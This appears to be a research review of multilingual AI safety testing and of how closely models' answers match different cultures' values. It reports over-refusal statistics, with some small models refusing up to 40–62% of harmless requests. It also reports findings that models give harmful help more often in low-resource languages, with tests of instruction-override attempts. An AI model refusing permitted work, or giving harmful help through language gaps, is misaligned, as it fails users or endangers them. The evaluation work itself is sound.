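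These averages include some large differences, with the two models up to 31 percentage points apart on the same kind of harm in Swahili. At least one model gave acceptable answers to attempts to override instructions only about half the time in each of Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Vij and colleagues tested each language in a single run and had few reviewers for most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

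### Why the results differ

The joint exercise mostly used languages with plenty of text. Aziz and colleagues put Mandarin, Japanese and French in their highest group and Korean and Farsi in the middle one. The refusal rates they measured fell by only 9 points between those two groups, close to what the governments found. The steep drop came in the lowest group, from which the joint exercise included only Swahili.

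The choice of model matters at least as much. Aziz and colleagues found that a small Gemma model refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refused 22.9%. Gemma's result is consistent with the governments' findings, but Qwen's alone would have suggested a severe problem. The joint exercise used a larger Gemma model and Mistral Large, so a modest gap is not surprising.

The studies also differed in what they counted and how they judged answers. A count of refusals may treat an acceptable answer as a failure, such as one that explains the law and suggests a legal alternative instead of refusing. The governments let people overrule the AI judge. Faruna relied on a list of English phrases, and the other studies used AI judges, with people checking a sample.

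The results are compatible. Larger models seem to lag a little in widely written languages, and small models often fail to refuse in low-resource ones. The smallest language in these tests is Igala, so they don't cover languages like Kalamang or Hula. A large model might do worse in Hula than in Swahili, or it might understand too little Hula to help anyone do harm.

### Recognising harm without refusing

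When a model answers a dangerous request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Because the answer looks the same in both cases, Aziz and colleagues tried in June 2026 to tell them apart by examining models' internal activity.

As a model processes a request, it computes a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and used the difference between the two averages to score new requests for harmfulness. They then scored requests in the smaller languages. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was true even in several languages in which the model rarely refused.

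The scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, however. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a model tends to refuse anything that scores above 5:

| Language | Typical harmful request | Typical harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 2 |
| Khmer | 4 | −1 |

Harmful and harmless requests in Khmer are still easy to tell apart, but the harmful ones no longer produce a strong enough internal signal for the model to refuse. When the researchers strengthened this signal, the models refused many more harmful requests in low-resource languages, which is good evidence that the signal affects refusal. Some harmful requests still got through, and the method worked less well for Llama until the researchers added examples in the target language.

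The evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. A model could also detect harm from one or two familiar words without understanding the rest of the request. The researchers also did not measure how many of the answers would have been useful when the models did not refuse. Dahir's Somali results for similar models suggest that many would not.

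### Incomprehension that passes for safety

Tests that count harmful answers instead of refusals can make a model look safer in a language it doesn't understand. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy demonstrated this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026). They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. Each model decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote an answer, and GPT-4o rated how harmful the answer was.

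The table shows the average for the four smallest models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Answers after fetching the page | English | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Unusable | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Refusals | about 25% | about 25% |

A report that gave only the first row would say that these models were safer outside English. But they refused no more often. Harmful answers fell by 11.6 points and unusable ones rose by 13.8, which more than accounts for the fall. Without the unusable answers, the harmful share hardly changes:

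English: 64.3 ÷ (100 − 8.2) = 70%

Lower-resource languages: 52.7 ÷ (100 − 22.0) = 68%

A separate comprehension test supports this reading. When the researchers asked the small models to state the aim of each request in English, the models were right for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0 to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. When the models understood a request, their responses were about as harmful as in English. The drop in harmfulness came mainly from requests they misunderstood.

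The table also leaves out requests for which the model never fetched the page. The small models fetched it for 61.7% of requests in English and 92.1% in the lower-resource languages. Combining the fetch rate with the table's rate for each model and language gives roughly 39 harmful answers per 100 requests in English and 48 in the other languages, so by this count the small models were less safe outside English.

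Four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, showed the opposite pattern, with the share of harmful answers rising from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. These models understood the requests much better than the small models did, so they were better able to carry them out. Developers who improve a model's Igbo without also improving its refusals in Igbo may make it more dangerous to Igbo speakers as well as more useful to them.

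The commercial models fetched the page more often in Igbo than in English only for harmful requests, where the rate rose from 39.1% to 73.3%. For harmless requests, the rate was about 95% in both languages.

These rates do not measure behaviour in ordinary chat, because the experiment supplied a page that directly assisted the harm. An AI model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and no human checked its sorting. No native speakers checked the harm ratings in the four lower-resource languages. The figures for unusable answers are therefore estimates, though the comprehension test makes the general pattern believable.

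*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, half of them safe and half unsafe by design. Three native speakers labelled every prompt. The study found that when models responded badly to unsafe prompts, the cause was often their poor command of the language. These models failed to help only by accident, so a later version with better Wolof, for example, might give the unsafe help requested.

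### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *PowerBench* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks on which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Across the lowest group of languages, Aziz and colleagues found that their three models refused 9.8% of harmless requests on average. The results for Swahili and Yoruba show how much that average conceals:

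| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% |

Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba at nearly the same rate, so its refusals did little to separate them. Its higher refusal rate on harmful requests in Yoruba than in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that it is safer in Yoruba. The judge wrongly reported refusals more often than it missed them, which may inflate some of these figures, but probably not enough to explain a rate of 39.8%.

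Other small models also over-refuse. Aya refused 34% of Dahir's harmless Somali requests. In IndicSafe, Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts (77 of 125), the highest rate for any model in any language tested.

Commercial models do far better, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four of them questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. If every language had the same number of questions, those two languages account for 14 of its 16 refusals. Over-refusal was even rarer in the newer models. GPT-5.4 refused two questions in total, o4-mini one, and Gemini 3 Flash none. These counts do not measure the medical accuracy of the answers.

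Refusals can also differ by language for reasons other than a shortage of data. Pan and Xu (2026), cited in *PowerBench*, found that Chinese developers' models refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench* used requests on other subjects, which 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as on average across eight languages. Chinese text is abundant, so the extra refusals on politics probably reflect what developers or the state wanted the models to avoid.

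### Translated requests and AI judges

A literally translated prompt makes the same request, but that request may be unnatural or even harmless for the new audience. In the joint exercise, Canadian reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test copyright violation, concerned a T.S. Eliot poem whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so helping with it would have been legal there. Machine translation also kept mixing Mandarin into the Cantonese, which took a great deal of correction.

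Writing each request afresh in the local language, as in Faruna's study, avoids this but loses the exact match with English. Azime and colleagues found a reasonable compromise. They set each scenario in a particular African country, wrote the requests about it in English and then translated them, so both versions had the same local setting. They generated the scenarios with Grok 3, partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics. Native speakers then rated how plausible and culturally authentic the scenarios were, which gave local people a say in what counted as a realistic danger, although an American model had produced the initial scenarios.

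Some of the gap between the English and Somali results could also come from models having practised on the English questions. Dahir took the requests from two widely used benchmarks and points out that models may have seen them in post-training, but had almost certainly never seen the Somali versions.

Judging the answers is just as difficult. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that AI judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, partly because they understand the answers poorly. It also warns that researchers tend to rely on a single judge. In the joint exercise, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Usually, the answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it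 because of the warning.

Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese and Mandarin are not low-resource languages, and in Swahili the two disagreed on no more than 5% of answers. Different people reviewed each language, and some may have been stricter than others. Manners also matter, since models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would be impolite. A program that searches for "I cannot" would miss many of those refusals even if someone translated the phrase.

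The other studies checked their judges with varying care. In IndicSafe, 18 bilingual annotators reviewed 3,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dahir agreed with Claude on all 74 answers in a spot-check, but was the only annotator, had also checked the translations, and knew Claude's labels. Claude's safety filter prevented it from labelling 34 of the 800 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Azime and colleagues trained new refusal detectors for African languages and report that these performed 43.9% better on average than existing ones, which suggests that researchers who used the older detectors had been miscounting refusals.

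### What developers publish by language

Developers test the safety of their models before release, but they report few results for low-resource languages. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's report, the differences between these languages were minimal, and the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests overall. All seven languages fall in the two higher groups used by Aziz and colleagues, where even small models do fairly well, so the result is weak evidence about how the model behaves in Yoruba or Khmer.

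Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that "output quality varies by language". Its summary gives overall safety results for harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers open models for classifying content, includes a first evaluation of performance in several languages. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later flagship model gives safer answers to harmful requests and makes fewer needless refusals than its predecessor.

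An overall rate can easily hide a failure in a small language. Suppose 1% of a test's harmful requests are in Yoruba, and the model refuses 98% of requests in every other language but only 50% in Yoruba:

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 50% = 97.5%

The overall rate falls by half a percentage point, which a reader would hardly notice. To reveal the problem, a developer would have to publish separate figures for Yoruba, including the share of answers that a Yoruba speaker found unusable.

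## Comparisons of model answers with people's stated values

To study whose opinions a model's answers resemble, researchers ask it questions from opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of people in particular countries. Refusal tests reveal very little about this because they measure which requests a model declines. Models' answers usually match those of people in rich Western countries better than those of people in poor ones, and models tend to make more errors about countries whose main language has little text online. Wealth, unusual values and the way researchers score the answers could each explain part of this pattern. The surveys cover almost none of the languages in archives.

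### From a survey question to a score

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has interviewed national samples in almost 120 societies. Researchers either ask a model for its own answers to the survey's questions or ask it to answer as someone from a named country would. The second method tests only how accurately the model describes the country.

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, named the country. They illustrate their method with the statement "It is a duty towards society to have children". They gave GPT-4o the survey's Swahili wording, told it to answer as a citizen of Kenya, and averaged three answers. In the illustration, Kenyans interviewed in Swahili average 8 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 4:

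(8 − 4) ÷ 8 = 50%

The team counted any difference of 50% or more as an error, so this difference counts as one. If the model had answered 5, the difference would have been 37.5% and would not have counted as an error.

An average hides disagreement within a country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, therefore had models give a percentage for every answer option. Here is an example with invented figures:

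| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The score depends on the gaps between the running totals. After the first option the totals are 40% and 10%, a gap of 0.3. After the second and third options the gaps are 0.4 and 0.3, so the distance is 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other:

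1 − (1.0 ÷ 3) = 0.67

This model's answers are the exact reverse of the country's opinion, yet it scores 0.67 out of 1. A model that gave each of the four options 25%, using no information about the country, would score 0.83. Small differences between published scores can therefore matter more than they seem to.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues questioned each model without naming a country, then compared its answers with surveys from 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

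### What 44% of the variance means

Kazemi and colleagues compared 21 languages, each paired with one country, on 94 questions. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest digital resources than for those with the most. The team measured resources by each language's share of websites, which ranged from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. On a logarithmic scale, the number of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates.

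Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the 21 error rates typically lie 10 percentage points from their mean, which makes the variance 100. Someone who predicts each error rate from the number of websites, using the best straight line, removes 44% of that variance and leaves 56:

√56 ≈ 7.5

The predictions would then typically miss by 7.5 points instead of 10. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't mean that 44% of GPT-4o's information about a country came from text in its language, although the paper's wording sometimes suggests this. GPT-4o made fewer errors for Swahili and Hindi than the availability of websites in those languages would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suspect this is because many Kenyans and Indians use English.

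The figure for the older GPT-4-turbo was 72%. Kazemi and colleagues think OpenAI relied less on web text for GPT-4o. The gap narrowed because GPT-4o did better in low-resource languages, but also because it did worse in some high-resource ones, most clearly in American English.

Leaving out Mandarin may have made the link between more resources and lower error rates look stronger than it was, because Mandarin had a very high error rate despite counting as high-resource. The team had some reason to exclude it, since the Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions.

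The 50% rule is also stricter at the low end of a scale than at the high end. Suppose a question asks whether divorce is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If a country averages 2 and the model answers 3.2, the answer is off by 60% and counts as an error. If another country averages 8 and the model answers 5, the answer is off by only 37.5% and passes, although it missed by more than twice as many points. The rule would therefore count more errors for countries where people firmly disapprove of such things. Ethical norms were one of three topics on which GPT-4o did noticeably worse in low-resource languages, along with security and political culture.

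### Wealth, unusual values and survey quality

Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for income per person or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. People in rich countries publish more online, and their opinions may be closer to those of the people who build and train models. The amount of web text would then predict accuracy even if it had no effect on accuracy.

Other studies have the same difficulty. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models matched a country's values better if the country had more web content in its language, and also if it had a larger economy. It notes that the United States was far above every other country in both alignment and web content, so a single country may produce much of the correlation. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), internet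 access explained 8 to 24% of the variance in models' errors, depending on the model, while income per person explained 11 to 27%.

The most informative study on this point is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). It used a different survey, in which over 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict each society's average ratings.

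The models made smaller errors about more developed societies, with a correlation of −0.72 between development and error. Development accounted for 52% of the variance in error, which is more than websites accounted for with GPT-4o but less than they did with GPT-4-turbo. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged across the scenarios, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it.

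A model that gives nearly the same answer for every society will produce this result. Suppose it always predicts 5, and the true figures are 5.5 in one society and 8 in another. Its errors are 0.5 and 3, even though it has equally little information about both. The models did underestimate the differences between societies, predicting differences that were on average less than half as large as the real ones.

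This weakens the case that models are more accurate about rich societies, but it doesn't show that missing text is harmless. More text about the second society might have led the model to answer 8. Eriksson and colleagues also measured development rather than the amount of text in each language, so their study tests the earlier claim only indirectly.

Survey quality is another possible explanation. Native speakers who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues found that the Hausa version asked about terrorism where the English one asked about crime. The Vietnamese version asked whether children suffer when a mother "spends too much time working", rather than when she works for pay. The model was given the same wording as the people interviewed, so such faults partly cancel out, but confusing questions make people's answers less reliable. Kazemi and colleagues also suggest that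 censorship keeps honest opinions off the web in countries such as Ethiopia and Tajikistan, where GPT-4o made many errors. People there may be just as careful about what they tell an interviewer.

The amount of training text alone doesn't explain some results. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers matched people's stated values surprisingly well in Mongolia and rather poorly in China, although the model handles Chinese well. The amount of text probably has some effect on accuracy, but 44% is not an estimate of its size.

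### Asking in a language and naming a country

If text in a language reflects its speakers' values, asking a question in that language should bring a model's answer closer to theirs. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight models and ten countries, with and without other hints about the country. Switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person had almost the same effect, and doing both raised the score to 0.859.

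Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found much less benefit. They gave four models 101 questions for 13 language-country pairs. The table shows how much closer each model came to the survey with prompts in the local language, compared with its ordinary answer in English. Negative figures mean it moved further away.

| Model | No country named | User says where they are from | Model answers as someone from there | Model predicts how someone from there would answer |
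|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best, or tied for best, for every model. GPT-5.4 started at a distance of about 0.34 from the survey, so its improvement of 0.073 closed about a fifth of that distance.

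Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, also found that naming the culture helped more than changing the language. They asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages. Doing both in a prompt worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues showed the models five worked examples and asked for percentages, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer, which can never fully match a divided population. Liu and colleagues also chose only countries that the survey had covered in a single language. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the models' answers to the Spanish questions, for example, with those of everyone interviewed in Spanish, in any country.

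Eriksson and colleagues found that asking models in local languages brought modest gains in 16 societies. One gain was that the models predicted larger differences between societies, though still not large enough. To check whether the extra differences were accurate, the team asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra differences matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two. The team also compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

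In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text. They had it answer as 12 Saudi and 12 American characters. The two groups' answers differed less in Arabic than in English, mainly because of the language of the questions rather than that of the character descriptions.

A model that gets better at a language does not necessarily get closer to the opinions of the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI. As the models' abilities grew, they clearly matched Portuguese speakers' opinions better, but the results for some other languages were inconsistent.

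Overall, the language of a question seems to have a small and unreliable effect, and naming the country usually has a larger one. This suggests that models learn much of what they can report about a country from text in other languages. For example, a model might learn the Senavi catch rule from an anthropologist's article in English.

That knowledge is also coarse. Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the country helped most with religion and much less with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and underestimated how high it is in China. Eriksson and colleagues found that models were fairly good at telling which societies disapprove of kissing or flirting in a given situation, but poor at doing the same for talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people may write more about what they find vulgar, which would give models less text from which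 to learn other customs.

### Training models on people's answers

Developers can also train a model directly on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small models, using answers from 14 countries. They had each model answer as particular people, described by country, age, sex, education and similar details. Training raised the models' alignment with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the diversity of the models' answers, measured as the average difference between answers given for people from different countries, fell from above 17 to below 11 in all six models. Among the real respondents, it is 37.9.

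One of their questions shows how this can happen. It asked how often people attend religious services and offered seven answers, the most popular of which 39% of people chose. A model that always gives this answer matches 39% of them. Now suppose the others are spread evenly over the remaining six answers, and a second model gives all seven in exactly the right proportions but can't tell who would choose which:

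0.39² + 6 × (0.61 ÷ 6)² ≈ 0.21

The second model describes the population perfectly but matches only 21% of individuals. A score that counts matches with individuals therefore rewards a model for leaving out minority views. If a group makes up 1% of a country, a model could get all of the group's distinctive views wrong and lose very few points.

A project in Sri Lanka began by asking local people. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept 40 values that more than half of them endorsed. They then wrote 1,000 test questions in English and Sinhala. Each gives two statements, and the model must decide whether one, both or neither is justifiable. Here are some of the scores:

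| Model | English | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 63.9% |
| Command-R | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 92.5% | 80.1% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, before training | 81.3% | 65.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, after training | 73.0% | 40.8% |

Gemma's score shows that a model can do very well on such a test in a language with little web text. But the 40 values include determination, health and hospitality, which most societies would endorse. Whether the prompt asked about Sri Lankan or universal values also made little difference. A model with good Sinhala and ordinary moral judgment would probably pass, so the test is weaker evidence that a model has learned what is distinctive about Sri Lanka.

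The team used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news into about 150,000 short English training examples, then translated them into Sinhala with Google Translate. They added 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from practice in Sinhala rather than from the values. Before training, 18.2% of its answers were in an invalid format, and afterwards none were. The same data made Aya-Expanse worse, perhaps because the training settings did not suit it.

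Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but neither the training data nor the test includes Tamil. The majority rule could also exclude a value that matters a great deal to a minority. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to add Tamil.

### Languages the survey leaves out

Liu and colleagues explain that the World Values Survey has its questionnaire translated into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. The survey's record for 2005 to 2009 defines its target population as adult residents, regardless of language. Speakers of a small language can therefore appear in the sample, but usually only if they answer in a larger language, and researchers cannot compare their answers with a model's answers in the small language.

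Liu and colleagues counted more than 50 translations in the latest round. With roughly 7,000 languages in the world:

50 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 0.7%

Even a well-known Indigenous language can fall below the threshold. Māori are just over 15% of New Zealand's population, but far fewer people have Māori as their first language, so the rule does not require a Māori questionnaire. Smaller peoples hardly appear in the survey at all. If it interviewed 1,200 people in Tanzania, where about 1,000 of the roughly 65 million inhabitants speak Hadza, it would have to be repeated about 50 times, on average, to find one Hadza speaker.

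The studies of AI models cover even fewer languages. Kazemi and colleagues studied 21 and required at least 175 respondents in each. Their low-resource group includes Hindi, which has 350 million native speakers by their count, and all 21 languages have at least five million. Their project grew out of work in Paraguay, where people told them that AI models don't understand Paraguayan values because they don't speak Guarani, but the study did not include Guarani. Wedgwood and colleagues used seven large languages.

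Extending the link between websites and errors to the languages in archives would be risky. The formula gives no prediction for a language with no websites, because zero has no logarithm. Errors might be very high for Kalamang, or a model might answer as it would for Indonesia as a whole, which could be right on some questions and badly wrong on others.

A small community could run its own survey, and a researcher could in principle question all of the roughly 130 speakers of Kalamang. But the questions would have to change. The World Values Survey's questions cover democracy, migration and religion in terms that work in dozens of countries, and they leave out local matters such as who should choose first from a large catch of fish.

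### Differences within countries

Most of these studies treat a country as if it were a culture. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing ten models' answers with those of about 50,000 individuals in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and money than to those of people with less, and closer to Protestants' answers than to Muslims'.

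Depending on the model, a person's country explained between 7 and 28% of the variance in how closely that person's stated values matched the model's answers. Fifteen personal characteristics, including age, income and religion, explained a similar amount. Country and personal characteristics together left more than half of the variance unexplained for every model. A national average is therefore a poor guide to what any one person thinks, and presumably to what a small ethnic group within the country thinks.

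The models' answers matched the stated values of Swedes better than those of Bulgarians by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single personal characteristic. Adjusting for differences in the make-up of each country's population hardly changed the gaps between countries.

Model answers matched the stated values of people who spent the most time on the internet better than average, but also those of people who spent the least. This fits poorly with the idea that models mainly reflect the people who write online. The answers also matched the values of people living on farms or in the countryside better than those of people in big cities.

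Wightman and colleagues avoided the World Values Survey partly because models were probably trained on its questions and published results. A model that had memorised a table of Kenyan answers could do well on Kenya without having learned anything from Swahili text. They also cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who caution that the survey's measures of values may not be comparable outside rich democracies.

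### From questionnaires to advice

Models can be sensitive to the form of a questionnaire. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite studies in which models favoured the first option or changed their answers when researchers reworded the question. This sensitivity may matter less for comparisons between countries. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, each model's scores for the countries stayed almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.96.

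A bigger problem is that people rarely ask chatbots to answer surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but warned against assuming that the models would behave the same way in ordinary use. The Sri Lankan project gives some reason for that caution. After training, Aya-Expanse wrote the best English explanations of how a situation relates to a Sri Lankan value, but had become worse at choosing between statements about the same values.

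It is also easy to mislabel a model's own opinions as American. When Eriksson and colleagues asked models for ratings without naming a society, the ratings were very close to those the models predicted for the United States, but less close to what Americans had actually said. Of 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how closely people's actual answers matched these ratings, depending on the model.

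*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tests advice instead, using ten prompts that describe personal dilemmas and end with "What should I do?" AI judges rate how individualist three models' advice is, and the study compares the ratings with World Values Survey scores for ten countries. Asking for advice is closer to how people use chatbots, but the comparison depends on how well the survey scores reflect each country's values. Japan gets 4.07 out of 5 for individualism and the United States 3.52, the reverse of what most people would expect. If those scores are misleading, a model could give a Japanese user suitable advice and still appear at odds with Japanese values.

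To find out whether models' questionnaire answers predict their advice, researchers would need to test the same models on both. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) partly does this by giving models both survey items and questions set in particular situations. For the Senavi, such a test could ask a model who chooses from a large catch, then ask it to draft the cooperative's plan for the cold store.

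## Whether missing languages mean missing values

The worry that AI models leave out the values of people who speak small languages usually rests on an argument like this:

1. A community's language carries its values.
2. That language is absent from a model's training data.
3. So the community's values are absent from the model.
4. So the model wrongs the community, or makes worse moral judgments than it otherwise would.

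The claim that a language carries values has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people teach and discuss their values in their own language. This is obviously true, but a model trained without that language could still learn the values through another one. On the strong reading, the values exist only in that language. A model trained without it would then lack them, but for many communities the strong reading is false.

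### Whether values exist only in one language

The Pueblos, self-governing Native American communities in the southwestern United States, are a useful test case because some of their leaders have written about language and values. The council of the Pueblo of San Ildefonso, a Tewa-speaking community, declares in its *Pueblo de San Ildefonso Code* that "Language is the mind, spirit, and soul of a people". Shendo (2024) testifies in *Redefining Education* that Jemez Pueblo regards its unwritten language, Towa, as the core of its existence as a nation.

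Both statements are in English, so a model that had never processed a word of Tewa or Towa could still learn from the statements how highly these Pueblos value their languages. The council might answer that it wrote its code for lawyers and officials, and that elders tell children other things in Tewa. That reply is fair, but it supports only the weak reading.

A defender of the strong reading could appeal to the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Its extreme form, linguistic determinism, holds that a language fixes what its speakers can think. If that were true, no English text could convey Senavi values. The moderate form, linguistic relativity, holds that habits of speaking influence habits of thinking. According to the research overview *Whorfian hypothesis*, scholars widely regarded the hypothesis as false in the later 20th century,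 until new experiments reopened the debate around 2000.

In *Linguistic Relativity*, Wolff and Holmes (2010) reviewed work on motion, colour, space, number and the understanding of false beliefs. They found support for the idea that language makes some distinctions hard to avoid, but not for the idea that it determines the basic categories of thought. Hungarian, for example, has separate everyday words for an elder and a younger brother, so its speakers have to consider age nearly every time they mention a brother. English speakers can ignore the difference or express it by adding one word.

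None of those topics is a moral one, so the evidence has little bearing on whether a language makes its speakers more generous or more respectful of elders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* notes that the hypothesis is closely related to several forms of relativism, including moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a society or some other framework. But neither view implies the other. People can share a language and disagree about morality, as Americans do about abortion, and peoples with unrelated languages can agree that a guest must be fed first.

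Words that are hard to translate are better evidence that missing languages can mean missing values. Machine translators have turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence that means "My elder brother is three years younger than me". In a community where the elder brother inherits the boat, such an error could misidentify the heir.

A harder example is the Māori word *mana*, which covers authority, prestige and spiritual power. New Zealanders use it in English, and a dictionary can define it in a line. But knowing the definition isn't enough to judge whether a chief who apologises in public gains mana or loses it. People learn that by hearing the word applied to many cases, and speakers of a language discuss such cases all the time. A model that had learned the definition but no cases could use the word fluently and still misjudge who deserves it. This seems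 to be the best reason to expect text in a language to add something about values that an English summary lacks.

Communities also go on having values after most of their members stop speaking the language. Debenport's *Business as Usual?* (2025) describes a Pueblo near El Paso, Texas, using pseudonyms for the community (San Pedro) and its language (Keiwa). Members say the Pueblo's last fluent speaker died in 2011. During the Covid pandemic, the language programme surveyed members online and received 213 replies in a week. Most respondents knew very little Keiwa, so they presumably wrote in English or Spanish. They expressed anger at the suppression of Indigenous languages and hope for a revival, and treated their lack of fluency as something that united them.

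San Pedro had largely lost its language by 2011 but still held most of its values, so a people's values do not exist only in its language. At another Pueblo that Debenport visited, however, elders spoke at length in Keiwa about why younger people needed the language for ceremonies as well as daily life. A prayer may have to be in Keiwa to count as that prayer. The strong reading may therefore hold for some practices, even though it fails for the community's values as a whole.

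### Values in outsiders' words

A model's training data about a small people may come mainly from anthropologists and missionaries. Scholars have written a great deal about the six Iroquois nations, which include the Mohawks, since Lewis Henry Morgan's account of 1851. Audra Simpson, an anthropologist and Kahnawake Mohawk, found in *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007) that this literature dwelt on ritual, harmony and timeless tradition. People at Kahnawake, a reserve in southern Quebec, did care about ceremony, but they connected it to nationhood, citizenship and justice, and they were arguing fiercely about who counted as a member.

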